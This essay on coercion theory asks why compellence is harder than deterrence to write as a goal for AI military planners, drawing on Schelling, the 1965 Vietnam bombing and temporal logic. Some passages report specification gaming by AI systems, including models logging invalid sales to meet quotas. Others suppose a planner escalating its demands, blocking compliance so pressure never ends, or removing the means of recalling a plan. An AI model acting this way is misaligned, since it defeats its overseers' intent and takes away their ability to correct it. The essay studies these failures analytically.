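# Why compellence is harder than deterrence to specify as an objective for an AI planner

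## Deterrence, compellence and the goals given to AI planners

Deterrence and compellence are the two forms of coercion, which means influencing an adversary's choice by threatening or inflicting harm that it can avoid by complying. Deterrence aims to keep the adversary from starting something, while compellence aims to make it do something or stop something it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no counterpart to "deterrence" for the more active kind of threat. Strategists have mostly used the distinction to think about wars and crises. It now also matters for software design, because armed forces use programs that draft and rank plans from a written goal, and "make them leave" may be a harder goal to write than "keep them out".

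### Coercion and brute force

Brute force means taking or destroying what one wants without needing the adversary to choose to comply. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, uses traffic to explain how this differs from coercion. A bulldozer can push through regardless of what other drivers want. Anyone else who insists on going first at a junction has to threaten a collision, and the threat works only if the other driver notices it and values his car. Similarly, a strong enough officer can knock a man out during an arrest, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a grip that hurts when he resists and eases when he cooperates.

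Coercion, unlike brute force, works only if the target, the side that receives the threat, can escape the harm by complying. Someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to give anything up. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military readers, Tami Davis Biddle draws a conclusion that officers tend to dislike: the target decides whether coercion succeeds, even when the challenger, the side making the threat, is far stronger.

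The same act can serve different purposes, and the right measure of success depends on the purpose. Schelling's example is jail, where success is measured by how many people are locked up if the aim is to keep criminals off the streets, but by how few have to be if the aim is to frighten people out of crime. A program scored on the number of people in jail would work towards confinement, even if the person who wrote the score had deterrence in mind.

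### A fence and a wall

Suppose a homeowner puts up a fence with a sign warning that she will prosecute trespassers. The fence is a small piece of brute force, since it obstructs people regardless of what they want. The sign is deterrence. Once it is up, she can go indoors, and she has what she wanted as long as nobody climbs over.

A month later she finds that her neighbour has built a wall on her side of the boundary. She tells him to take it down by Friday or she will sue. This is compellence because the neighbour has to do something, and doing nothing now counts as defiance. If she had caught him with the wall half built and told him to stop, that would be compellence too, because he would have to break off what he was doing. Schelling treats such cases as close relatives of compellence, mainly because of their timing.

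Not everyone uses the words this way. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, Alexander George and William Simons avoid "compellence". They use "coercive diplomacy" for threats that aim to stop or reverse an opponent's move, and "blackmail" for threats that aim to extract something new. In 2020, Biddle found a worse confusion in an unpublished draft of American joint doctrine, which used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. Under that definition, an officer or a program ordered to "compel" could skip the threat and take what was wanted by force.

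The two sides may also disagree about the starting point. Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, recounts a dispute among scholars over American threats against China in the 1950s. From Washington's perspective, the threats protected Taiwan and were deterrent, but from Beijing's they forced China to accept the division of its own country. Sechser proposes a material test, under which a threat is compellent if it demands a change in the facts on the ground, whatever either side thinks of those facts. Tim Sweijs and Mattia Bertolini (2023), in *Dancing in the Dark*, a study from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), doubt that anyone can reliably separate deterrence from compellence, since "halt" and "advance no further" may describe the same demand. This doubt matters more for historians, who have to classify crises in which each government had its own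 baseline, than for someone writing a goal. The goal's writer can pick a date and a state of affairs and measure everything from there, though the other side may still dispute that baseline.

### What an AI planner does with a goal

An AI planner is software that searches for or drafts courses of action, the military term for candidate plans, to achieve a stated objective. Such software is no longer experimental. *Beyond Targeting* (Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run US military operations, held licences for the same AI decision-support system. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways) describes systems that present commanders with ranked courses of action, and *The Machine Staff* (Josh Richards and Gabe Arrington, 2026) describes a system at Nellis Air Force Base whose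 task was to build courses of action.

A planner's objective is the written goal or scoring rule it uses to rank possible courses of action. In the simplest design, the planner generates candidate plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores each prediction and ranks the plans from best score to worst. The rule may be a formula or, if the planner is a language model, a paragraph of instructions with a marking scheme. Anything the rule's author wanted but left out has no effect on the ranking, so two plans can score the same even if one of them would horrify the author.

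In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Tim Rudner and Helen Toner (2021) separate three things that people easily confuse: what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system does. Their example is a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place reasonably soon, with nothing broken. The designer may write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. The designer may find out whether the formula matches what they wanted only when the robot moves.

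A poor stand-in can lead to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as written but in a way its author did not want. In *Specification gaming*, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over beside the blue one, which raised the bottom face. A fuller objective would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but the designers had not thought they needed to write those conditions. Krakovna and colleagues add that the problem can worsen as systems become more capable, because a stronger search may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

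Unlike a robot arm, a language model has absorbed a great deal about what people ordinarily mean, so a model asked to get the wall removed by Friday would be unlikely to suggest dynamite. That understanding probably covers many everyday omissions, but not all of them. Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. Every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in a majority of the settings, Grok 4 most often and two Claude models least often. In four pairs of open models, the version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its task between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor. Telling a model not to exploit a particular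 feature of the task reduced the behaviour considerably but did not eliminate it. Because the researchers designed each setting to contain a loophole, the rates do not indicate how often a planner would misbehave in ordinary use, but they do show that a model can pursue a score it can see even when it understands that people want something else.

A designer could also let the system learn from people's verdicts on its results instead of writing the full rule. Krakovna and colleagues note that judging whether someone has achieved an outcome is often easier than specifying it in advance. This is plainly true for Lego blocks, but people judging threats would have to know whether a threat had worked, which is a separate difficulty.

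### Harder to specify, to achieve or to measure

"Compellence is harder than deterrence" can mean that it is harder to specify, to achieve or to measure. It is harder to specify if whoever writes the objective has to decide more before it picks out the right outcomes. It is harder to achieve if targets give in less often, and harder to measure if observers have more trouble telling afterwards whether the threat worked. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

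Most of the literature is about achieving compellence rather than specifying it. Sechser lists four reasons scholars have given for thinking that compellence succeeds less often than deterrence. The challenger has to move first, which makes its threat less believable. Giving in may invite further demands. Yielding in public is humiliating. People also resist losing what they have more strongly than they pursue gains. All four are reasons for a target to refuse or disbelieve a threat, so they would apply even if the planner had a complete and accurate description of the demand.

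A precisely specified demand can still have no chance of being met. "Hand over your house by noon on Friday" leaves little doubt about what is wanted or when, and any passer-by could check the result, but no neighbour would comply. A neighbour may gladly agree to a vague demand such as "be more considerate", but the two households could then argue for years about whether he has been.

Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35% of the time. Sweijs compiled 87 ultimata issued between 1920 and 2020 and found compliance in almost half, according to HCSS's launch notice for *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*. An ultimatum combines a specific demand, a deadline and a threat of violent punishment. These clearer terms may explain the higher rate, but the comparison can't establish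 that, because challengers choose when to issue an ultimatum and may choose cases in which they expect the target to give in.

Showing that compellence is harder to achieve than deterrence requires a success rate for deterrence as well as for compellence, and researchers have not agreed on one for deterrence. James Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, describes a long dispute in which some researchers argued that virtually no robust cases of successful deterrent threats exist. He traces the dispute to the way states select themselves into confrontations. A government that expects a firm response may never start the quarrel, so the crises historians can count are a skewed sample of the cases where deterrence was operating.

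Compellence may even be easier to measure than deterrence. The homeowner can look out of the window on Saturday morning and see whether her neighbour has demolished the wall. It is harder to tell whether the sign on her fence works, because a year without trespassers may only mean that nobody wanted to climb over. Sweijs and Bertolini compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. An adversary that stays put may have been deterred, may have lacked the means to attack, or may never have intended to. Compellence has a similar problem, since the neighbour might have been planning to demolish the wall anyway, but a visible change soon after a demand is better evidence that a threat worked than a long absence of change. A planner scored on attacks that do not occur could therefore get a perfect score by threatening countries that had no plans to attack anyone.

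Deterrence is not always easy to specify either. The first fault that Sweijs and Bertolini list in assessments of deterrence is failure to define the behaviour to be deterred. Their example is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, where analysts' verdicts on NATO deterrence each assume a different objective. Analysts have said that it failed, because Russia used force; that it succeeded, because the war had not spread beyond Ukraine; and that it was not tested, because Ukraine is not a NATO member.

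### The terms of a coercive objective

George and Simons break a full ultimatum into a demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment. They give the policy maker four "empty boxes" to fill: what to demand, whether and how to create urgency, what punishment to threaten, and whether to offer something in return. These boxes describe the threat as the target will receive it. A planner's objective also has to rank outcomes, including those in which the target does half of what it was told. It may need some or all of these terms:

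- The success condition defines which events count as achieving the objective, for instance that the wall is gone and the ground is clear.
- The time limit fixes the date by which those events must have happened or, for a prohibition, the period over which the forbidden act must not happen.
- The partial-compliance rule gives a value to compliance that is incomplete, late, reversible or impossible to verify, such as a wall lowered by half.
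- The stop rule fixes when pressure must end, whether because the target has complied or because the cost has passed some limit.
- The assurance is the promise, stated or implied, that a target which complies will face neither the punishment nor further demands.

Governments often leave some of these details out. Explicit deadlines are rare in the threats that Sechser collected, and he suggests that leaders prefer to keep their options open. A person who sets no deadline can still choose one later, as when the homeowner decides in October that she has waited long enough. But a planner whose objective contains no date will rank a plan that brings the wall down in ten years equally with one that brings it down this week, unless another term in the objective favors one of them.

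## Schelling's argument that demands need more terms than prohibitions

The homeowner who wants the wall gone has to specify more than a date. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes what a demand has to contain that a prohibition can often leave out. He was writing about messages to an adversary, not instructions to a program, and a message can differ from the objective behind it. A government may know exactly what it wants without saying so, or announce a demand it has never thought through. Still, an adversary trying to make the pressure stop needs many of the same details as a planner determining which outcomes count as success.

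### Who has to move

Suppose a driver parks across a road to block another car. He then has nothing more to do, and the other driver has to decide whether to crash. If she threatens to ram him unless he moves, he can sit still, but she has to build up so much speed that she can no longer stop in time and only he can prevent the collision. Schelling adds that even this may fail, because a parked car can take longer to start than a moving one takes to stop. Each side wants to leave the other the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster, a phrase Schelling borrows from accident law.

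A deterrer can usually leave the target the last chance to avoid a clash by digging in or laying mines, and then waiting. It threatens punishment only if the target acts. A challenger who wants to compel often has to start the punishment and continue it until the target acts, because nothing else would convince anyone that the punishment is coming.

If the challenger must keep punishing the target until it acts, the punishment has to be something the challenger can bear for as long as the target holds out. A trip-wire can set off a bomb far out of proportion to what it protects, because the bomb never explodes if the threat works. But if a man waves the same bomb and orders people to move, nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Schelling also cites the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to find out where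 the money is. The captive keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because the captive couldn't tell them where it is with his throat cut.

Some challengers impose risk instead of steady harm, like a passenger who rocks a boat until his companion agrees to row. He would not capsize it on purpose, but he might by accident. Time matters here too, because the risk accumulates. If each day of a confrontation carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total chance is about 7% over a week and 26% over a month.

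Having to move first mainly makes compellence harder to achieve, but it also means the objective must specify how much harm or risk is acceptable and when to give up if the target never yields. The example of the two cars does not show how often compellence fails, however. Antulio Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, notes that by the 1980s critics were questioning whether more active coercion had to be more difficult.

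### By when, and how far

A prohibition can leave the timing to the adversary. Someone who threatens to shoot anyone who crosses a line doesn't need to set a date, because they will shoot only when somebody crosses, and they hope nobody does. A demand needs a deadline because otherwise, as Schelling puts it, "tomorrow never comes". The deadline must be long enough to make compliance possible but short enough to make it necessary.

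The challenger can't pick the date freely, because the time needed to comply plus the time needed to confirm it has to fit within the time for which the challenger can keep up the pressure. Schelling gives the example of a six-week bombing campaign that is supposed to end once the insurgents have been quiet for six months, so the campaign would be over before they could meet the condition.

If the behaviour takes too long to observe, the challenger needs a threat that it can renew, or a pledge or hostage to hold after the pressure ends. Schelling cites Lord Portal's account of British aircraft bombing the villages of Arab tribesmen after warning them to leave. The British wanted the tribes to stop raiding, but their terms also included a fine and literal hostages, which the tribes could hand over at once. These terms make sense in bargaining, but a planner that scored the fine and the hostages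 as its objective would record complete success on the day they arrived, even if the raids began again a month later.

A demand also has to specify how much the target must do. "Stop where you are" is clear enough, but "go back" leaves open how far, and "cooperate" has no obvious end. Schelling notes that it was obvious what the Western garrison in West Berlin would resist, but if those troops had entered East Berlin to make Soviet forces give way, the move would not have shown how far the Soviets were supposed to withdraw. He imagines a similar problem with a Western expedition to relieve Budapest in 1956, when Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian uprising. If the Soviets had given way at first, the demand might have grown from Budapest to all of Hungary, and then perhaps beyond.

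Schelling uses the word "connectedness" for the link between what a challenger threatens and what it wants. If the Soviet Union had wanted Pan American Airways to stop flying through the Berlin air corridor, it could in principle have harassed the airline's planes over the Pacific and announced the reason. Harassing them in the corridor would have made the demand clearer and suggested that flights elsewhere were not at issue. After harassment over the Pacific, the airline might have wondered what else Moscow would demand before it stopped. A planner looking for the easiest way to hurt an airline might well choose the Pacific, unless its objective gave some weight to what the airline would understand.

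The deadline and extent of a demand make compellence harder to specify and to achieve. The designer has to choose them, and a target that can't work them out may not know how to comply. A deterrent objective has to specify a boundary, but the designer can often copy it from a map.

### Assurances the target has to take on trust

"One more step and I shoot" implies the promise "and if you stop, I won't". In deterrence, each day that the intruder stays back and nobody fires makes this promise a little more believable. In compellence, the target has to believe the promise before complying. Schelling's example is an order to move back a mile, with the promise not to shoot and not to try for a second mile. A long record of keeping such promises would help, but little in the order itself can prove that whoever gives it won't try for the second mile.

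Punishment that has already begun makes the promise even harder to believe. In a footnote, Schelling recalls using the vague threat of his anger to make a child behave. The threat stopped working once another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already". Deterrence can fail in the same way, because a country that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first.

A challenger may also break its promise without having planned to. Schelling observes that starting a coercive campaign disturbs the situation and tempts governments to revise their aims partway through. An AI planner could also increase its demands, simply by following its objective exactly. If every extra concession raises the score, the best plan after the target concedes may be to demand more. The designer can remove that incentive by awarding nothing for concessions beyond the original demand. However, the people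 in charge could still write a new objective afterward, and the target knows this. An assurance is thus fairly easy to write down, and most of the difficulty is in getting anyone to believe it, which later experiments have tried to measure.

### Compliance that looks like submission

A country that gives in to a deterrent threat can say it never meant to act. In the 1960s China was still saying it would take Quemoy, a Taiwan-held island just off the Chinese coast, at a time of its choosing. By contrast, complying with a demand means doing something visible soon after being told to.

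Schelling illustrates the difference with Fidel Castro's decision to cut off the water supply to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. If a drought had dried up the supply and tankers had cost too much, the Americans might have left without embarrassment. If they had left because Castro cut off the water, everyone would have seen the same departure as submission. Similarly, bombing North Vietnam may have given the country's leaders more reason to comply with American wishes, but it also made compliance more humiliating.

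This mainly makes compellence harder to achieve, but it can also affect the deadline. Peter Huggins's *Airpower and Gradual Escalation* (2000) quotes a later passage of *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling says that a target may need time to find a way of complying "that does not appear too submissive". Whoever writes the objective also has to decide whether visible submission is part of the goal. Schelling thought that President Kennedy wanted it from the Soviet Union over the missiles in Cuba, whereas in Vietnam the Americans mostly wanted the support for the insurgents to shrink, and a public surrender would only have made that harder.

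### Deeds, results and North Vietnam in 1965

In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. One of its aims was to make the government in Hanoi stop supporting the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. It was not obvious what stopping support would involve. Schelling's list of the kinds of support includes supplies, training, sanctuary for the wounded, radio relays, advisers, propaganda and moral support. He suspected that Washington did not know which of these mattered most or which Hanoi could withdraw quickly, and Hanoi may not have known either.

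A challenger can demand a result instead of specific actions, like a father who tells his son to get better grades without telling him how. But the target may try hard and fail, or succeed by luck without trying. Schelling concludes that compliance with such demands is "usually arguable and often visible only in retrospect".

Either choice could mislead a planner. If its objective counted Hanoi's actions, Hanoi could withdraw the listed units while the insurgents carried on with local recruits, and the planner would record a success. If the objective counted attacks in the South, bad weather might reduce them, and the planner would attribute the drop to the bombing.

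Schelling said that too little was public in 1966 to judge what Washington had really demanded. Government papers released since then show that officials drafted terms that mixed actions with results. In a memorandum reproduced in LibreTexts' *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam 24 March 1965*, Assistant Defense Secretary John McNaughton drafted terms under which the United States would stop the strikes and hold back large troop deployments if North Vietnam withdrew named units from the South, ended infiltration, stopped communicating with the Vietcong, and brought Vietcong attacks to an end. An observer could in principle check whether a named unit had withdrawn, but an end to the attacks depended on what the Vietcong did. The Pentagon Papers summarise McNaughton's conditions for a later pause, which also mixed actions with results and required Hanoi to make the Vietcong stop attacking.

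In early 1965 Maxwell Taylor, the American ambassador in Saigon, tried to draft terms in *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State*. Hanoi was to stop infiltration and bring about an end to the insurgency. In return it would receive trade talks and other benefits, if the Americans judged that it was complying "faithfully and effectively". Taylor worried that Hanoi would stall until it had a ceasefire in all but name, or that the Vietcong would go underground and reappear later, but he also worried about setting conditions too strict to work. He admitted having "no sure fire formulae". As an objective for a planner, his terms included a rough success condition but no rule for partial compliance.

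The message that Washington tried to deliver in May was vaguer than either draft. In the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced a bombing halt from noon on 12 May "running into next week". The Americans would watch for "significant reductions" in armed actions by forces that North Vietnam could decisively influence. Rusk gave no figure, baseline or exact end date, and reserved the right to resume bombing at any time. North Vietnam's ambassador in Moscow refused to accept the message. President Johnson resumed the strikes on 18 May, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of May 10*. Even if Hanoi had wanted to cooperate, less than a week was hardly long enough to tell a real reduction in guerrilla attacks from an ordinary lull.

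The vagueness may have been deliberate. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, suggests that the pause was meant more to prepare for heavier bombing than to draw a concession. It also compares the American negotiating terms to a "cease and desist" order that, to Hanoi, amounted to a demand for surrender, so Washington was asking for a great deal without saying exactly what.

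Daniel Ellsberg took part in the American decisions of 1964 and 1965 and later studied them. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, says that officials had lists of specific hopes but never spelled out precise demands to Hanoi, publicly or privately. Schelling had left open the possibility that Johnson was being explicit through secret channels, and Ellsberg's account rules that out. By that account, the officials doubted that any pressure would make Hanoi do what they had listed, disagreed about how much the attempt was worth, and did not want to commit to terms they might later compromise. An option called "progressive squeeze-and-talk" gained supporters partly because it left open what the talks would cover and when they would start or end.

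A written objective would have exposed that disagreement. According to the Pentagon Papers, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy mainly wanted the bombing to help the struggle in the South, for instance by raising the Saigon government's morale. Taylor mainly wanted to coerce Hanoi. A raid that encouraged Saigon but hardened Hanoi would have scored well under Bundy's objective and badly under Taylor's. To write an objective that satisfied both men, someone would have had to decide how to trade one aim against the other.

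Rolling Thunder's demand was poorly specified, but that may have had little to do with the campaign's failure. Ellsberg thinks there was essentially no chance that Hanoi would make significant concessions in response to the bombing, because its leaders saw the struggle as vital. Echevarria writes that it is still unclear why the campaign failed to bring Hanoi to negotiate.

### Demands that a machine could check

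Journalists criticised Johnson in early 1965 for not making his objectives clear. Schelling partly defended him, arguing that vague demands are hard to understand but can be less embarrassing to meet. If any European journalist could have known exactly what Johnson wanted and recognised it when it happened, Hanoi could have complied only in public.

An AI planner could easily check compliance with "Withdraw these three regiments by 1 June", because the demand specifies which regiments must leave and by when. That precision would also make it difficult to obey without everybody noticing. "Show less enthusiasm for the insurgency" would let Hanoi change course quietly, but a program would have little to count. A planner that favoured demands it could verify with confidence would therefore tend to choose the ones a proud government would find hardest to accept.

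The planner's objective can differ from the message sent to the target. A planner could use an exact success condition while its operators sent the target only a vaguer hint. The operators could also make a precise demand through a private channel and check compliance with secret intelligence. Schelling seems to have meant something like this when he suggested communicating demands "more privately and noncommittally".

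A target that receives only a hint may do the wrong thing in good faith and then suffer for missing a condition nobody told it about. A private demand preserves appearances only if the deed is easy to hide. A target might be able to hide that it had stopped sending radio messages to insurgents, but it probably could not hide three regiments marching home. Secrecy can therefore reduce the conflict, especially for small deeds, but not remove it.

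### Coercing a government

The drivers, pirates and fathers in Schelling's examples are individuals who can change their minds. He warns that a government is different, because persuading some of its members may not be enough and the people who feel the threat most may not be in charge. He argues that Japan's surrender in 1945 owed as much to shifts in who held authority as to changes of opinion. Some of Hitler's generals could be coerced even though he could not, but their plot against him failed.

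An AI planner that treated "Hanoi" as one person with a breaking point might predict that more pain always brings compliance closer, when more pain could instead strengthen the faction that refuses to yield. Whoever writes the planner's objective also has to specify whose action counts as compliance. A foreign minister's promise, an order from the ruling party and the departure of troops are different events, and a government may produce one without the others. Compellence is therefore harder to specify, as well as to achieve, when the target is a government. Deterring a government raises the same problem less often, because inaction does not require ministers, generals and officials to carry out a new policy together.

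The challenger is also a government with domestic politics. Ellsberg complains that strategic analysts almost always present conflict as a duel between the president and a personalised foe, leaving out the politics on both sides. That is too sweeping a description of Schelling, given his warning about governments, but Ellsberg adds an example from American politics. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson gained votes by implying that he would not lead the country into a large war in Asia. Hanoi could see that and could reasonably doubt that American voters would tolerate a long war, and a clearer ultimatum would not have changed those voters' minds.

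### The ideal compellent action

Schelling combines most of these points in one description of what an "ideal compellent action" would do. An author who used that description as a specification would have to define a great deal.

| Condition | What the author would have to write | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It causes little harm if the target complies and great harm if it does not | A definition of compliance, and a value for the harm in each case | Pressure may hurt the target before it has had time to respond |
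| It fits the time in which the target can comply | A time limit based on how quickly the target can act | The challenger may not know how quickly that is |
| Once it has begun, the challenger can't recall or stop it | A commitment that takes away the challenger's own choice | Governments can usually call off what they start |
| It stops automatically when the target complies | A stop rule triggered by an event that someone or something can detect | The parties may disagree about whether the target has complied |
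| The adversary understands all of this | A requirement about what the target believes | Each side may think that the other can still prevent the harm |

Schelling adds in an aside that the target must find the demand more acceptable than the punishment, and must not lose more prestige or self-respect by complying than the threat is worth. These conditions depend on the target's values, so someone writing the planner's objective could state them correctly and still not know whether a plan met them.

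Schelling thinks such actions are rare in international politics because they usually need a physical or legal arrangement that keeps the challenger from backing out. An armed convoy on the road to Berlin might come close, if turning back were possible but intolerably damaging. Most actions leave more room for doubt. When either side can still stop, the confrontation becomes a test of nerves. If the challenger can't recall the action but compliance doesn't end it automatically, the target must worry about further demands. The challenger can stop some other punishments whenever it likes, whether or not the target has complied.

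The requirement that the challenger be unable to stop would be dangerous if copied literally into a planner's objective, because it would reward plans for removing the means of calling them off. Schelling saw the value of an escape hatch, since a challenger may find that it misjudged the adversary, demanded the impossible or failed to make itself understood. But an adversary that knows the challenger has a way out can wait for the challenger to use it. Whoever writes the objective therefore has to trade the credibility of the threat against people's ability to correct it, and Schelling's ideal does not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

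Huggins reads Schelling's ideal as describing a graduated campaign, in which a challenger increases force step by step. Schelling's text gives this reading only limited support. A graduated campaign can cause little harm at first and more later, but its commanders can normally pause it. According to the Pentagon Papers, Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would not approve even a multi-week bombing programme in advance, and preferred to issue weekly guidance. They could therefore stop Rolling Thunder at any time, whether or not North Vietnam complied, which is close to the opposite of what Schelling described.

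### Where the distinction weakens

Schelling warned against pressing the contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence too far. His first difficult case is a threat meant to stop something already under way, such as an order to leave a wall half built. If the activity is spy-plane flights or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, the target must obviously stop all of it. With subversion, even "all of it" is unclear, because outsiders may be unable to see the activity or tell who is responsible. How hard it is to specify such a demand therefore depends more on how well anyone can define the activity than on whether the demand is compellent.

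Deterrence can also become active if a defender fails to make its threat believable in advance and starts resisting only after an attack has begun, hoping the attacker will stop once it sees how much harm it will suffer. Schelling mentions the fifteenth-century Swiss, who gained a reputation for obstinate courage partly through the way they lost battles. An objective for this kind of defence would need terms that an objective for guarding a quiet border would not, such as how long to keep fighting and how much of a withdrawal to accept.

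Some prohibitions are unclear from the start. The American commitment to help defend Quemoy depended on whether a Chinese attack was a prelude to an attack on Taiwan itself, and geography alone could not settle that. An adversary can also break a truce in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. Schelling compares this to loading a camel one straw at a time. A planner told to deter violations would need a threshold for responding, and an adversary that guessed the threshold could stay just below it.

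Compellence can also have some of the advantages of deterrence, as when the American naval quarantine of Cuba left Soviet ships to decide whether to sail on. Schelling thinks the difference between the two may disappear once a war becomes fluid, because taking, holding and recovering territory can call for much the same strategy. In Korea, for example, American troops were often on the defensive in the North and on the offensive in the South. The side that held the territory first may still have a clearer demand, since it can point to the original boundary. A demand to go back behind the old border specifies how far to withdraw about as clearly as a prohibition on crossing it specifies where to stop, but the demand still needs a deadline.

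## The two goals written in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for stating how facts may change over time. Engineers use it to check software and to build controllers for robots and vehicles, because a computer can test whether a history satisfies a formula. In the simplest version, linear temporal logic, a history is an endless sequence of moments, and a basic statement such as "the wall is gone" is true or false at each moment. The operator G ("globally") means a statement is true now and at every later moment. F ("finally") means it is true now or at some later moment, and ¬ means "not".

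Let x be the forbidden act and y the demanded result. The goal of deterrence is then G ¬x, "always not x", and the goal of compellence is F y, "eventually y". Neither formula is harder to write than the other, and F y is equivalent to ¬G ¬y, "not always not y". The two goals differ in how much an observer can learn by watching.

### What a finite record can show

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for two kinds of requirement on a program. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Earlier proofs dealt with programs that finish with an answer, but Lamport was interested in concurrent processes that mostly never finish.

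*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of both safety and liveness. A requirement is a safety property if every history that violates it reaches an "irremediable" point, after which no continuation could satisfy it. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite history, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that satisfies the requirement.

"Always not x", where x is a trespass, is a safety property. A single trespass violates it permanently, but even forty years without one don't prove that it holds, because somebody may climb the fence tomorrow. "Eventually y", where y is the removal of the wall, is a liveness property. It is satisfied on the day the wall comes down, but it can't be shown to have failed however long the wall stands. A program monitoring both goals could therefore detect only failure of the first and only success of the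 second.

The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* give the example of Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations. When Soviet officials told him they would answer about their missiles in Cuba in "due course", he replied that he was prepared to wait until hell froze over. His demand was F y, so the Soviet Union could have made every missile operational without violating it.

### Adding a deadline

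Deterrence is a safety property, but compellence is a liveness property only if the demand has no deadline. The formula F≤T y means "y at some moment up to date T". If y is "the wall is gone" and T is Friday, the formula means that the wall is gone today or on some later day up to Friday. If the wall is still standing on Saturday morning, nothing that happens afterward can satisfy the demand, so the demand is a safety property too. The distinction between safety and liveness therefore doesn't explain why compellence with a deadline is harder to specify than deterrence.

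Because a demand with a deadline is a safety property, it can't also be a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider show that the only requirement of both kinds is the one that every history satisfies. Signal temporal logic, a version of the notation used to monitor physical systems, builds time windows into its operators. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) explains that "always" within a window is the negation of "eventually not" within the same window. A demand with a deadline is therefore the negation of a prohibition over that window. For example, demanding that the wall come down by Friday means requiring that it not stand all the way through Friday.

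| Goal | Formula | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever trespasses | G ¬x | Yes, at the first trespass | No |
| The wall comes down some day | F y | No | Yes, when it comes down |
| Nobody trespasses up to date D | G≤D ¬x | Yes, at the first trespass | Yes, once D has passed |
| The wall comes down by date T | F≤T y | Yes, once T has passed | Yes, when it comes down |
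| The wall comes down some day and stays down for ever | F G y | No | No |

The last row is the version of compellence that most challengers probably want. Without dates, it is harder to check than either of the simple goals, because the neighbour can always rebuild the wall and can always demolish it again. Dates solve this problem too. The formula F≤T G≤H y means that the wall is gone by T and stays gone until a later date H, and anyone who can see the garden and knows the date can check this.

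### What the deadline leaves open

The formula is well-formed with any deadline T, so the choice of T has to come from outside the logic. If the wall comes down by Friday, it also comes down by the end of the year. A later deadline is therefore never harder to meet, and a planner that could set T itself would do best by setting it as late as possible. Schelling's limits on a deadline depend on how fast the target can comply and how long the challenger can keep up the pressure, so someone has to find out those facts and add them to the specification.

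Someone also has to define when y is true. A basic statement in temporal logic is either true or false, so a wall lowered by half must count as either "gone" or "not gone". Partial credit requires numerical scoring, which is a different kind of objective. The forbidden act x needs a definition too, which must settle whether a toe over the boundary is a trespass.

A deadline does not stop the pressure either, and neither does writing the goal as "the lawsuit continues until the wall is gone". Alpern and Schneider analyse "until" as a safety property joined to a liveness property: the lawsuit does not lapse before the wall is gone, and the wall is eventually gone. They prove that every requirement can be divided this way. In English, "until" also suggests that the lawsuit then ends, but neither property restricts what happens after the wall is gone, so a planner could keep suing a neighbour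 who had fully complied.

The promise to stop therefore needs its own clause, such as "if the wall is gone, the lawsuit ends". But "if A, then B" is also true whenever A is false, and software can satisfy the formula by making A false, without being told to. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a six-cell maze, where each robot has two corners to keep visiting. The requirement was that if the second robot keeps reaching its corners, the first must keep reaching its own. An existing tool produced a strategy in which the first robot moves to one of the second's corners and stays there forever. The second robot then can't keep reaching both its corners, so the requirement is satisfied.

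A coercive planner could keep its promise in the same way. It might block the neighbour's drive so that no demolition crew can reach the wall, or bomb the bridges an army would need to withdraw. The target then can't comply, so the planner never has to stop. Majumdar and colleagues prevent this by adding the condition that the other side must always have some way to do its part. Compellence needs this condition because the target has to act in order to comply, whereas deterrence usually satisfies it automatically because a target can nearly always do nothing.

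### Whose act it is

If the homeowner hires a bulldozer on Thursday and flattens the wall herself, F≤T y is true even though she has coerced nobody. Deterrence has the same problem, because a first strike that destroys every weapon the adversary owns makes G ¬x true. Schelling lists "disarm and disable" alongside "repel and expel" among the things a country can do by force alone, so brute force can make either formula true without coercion.

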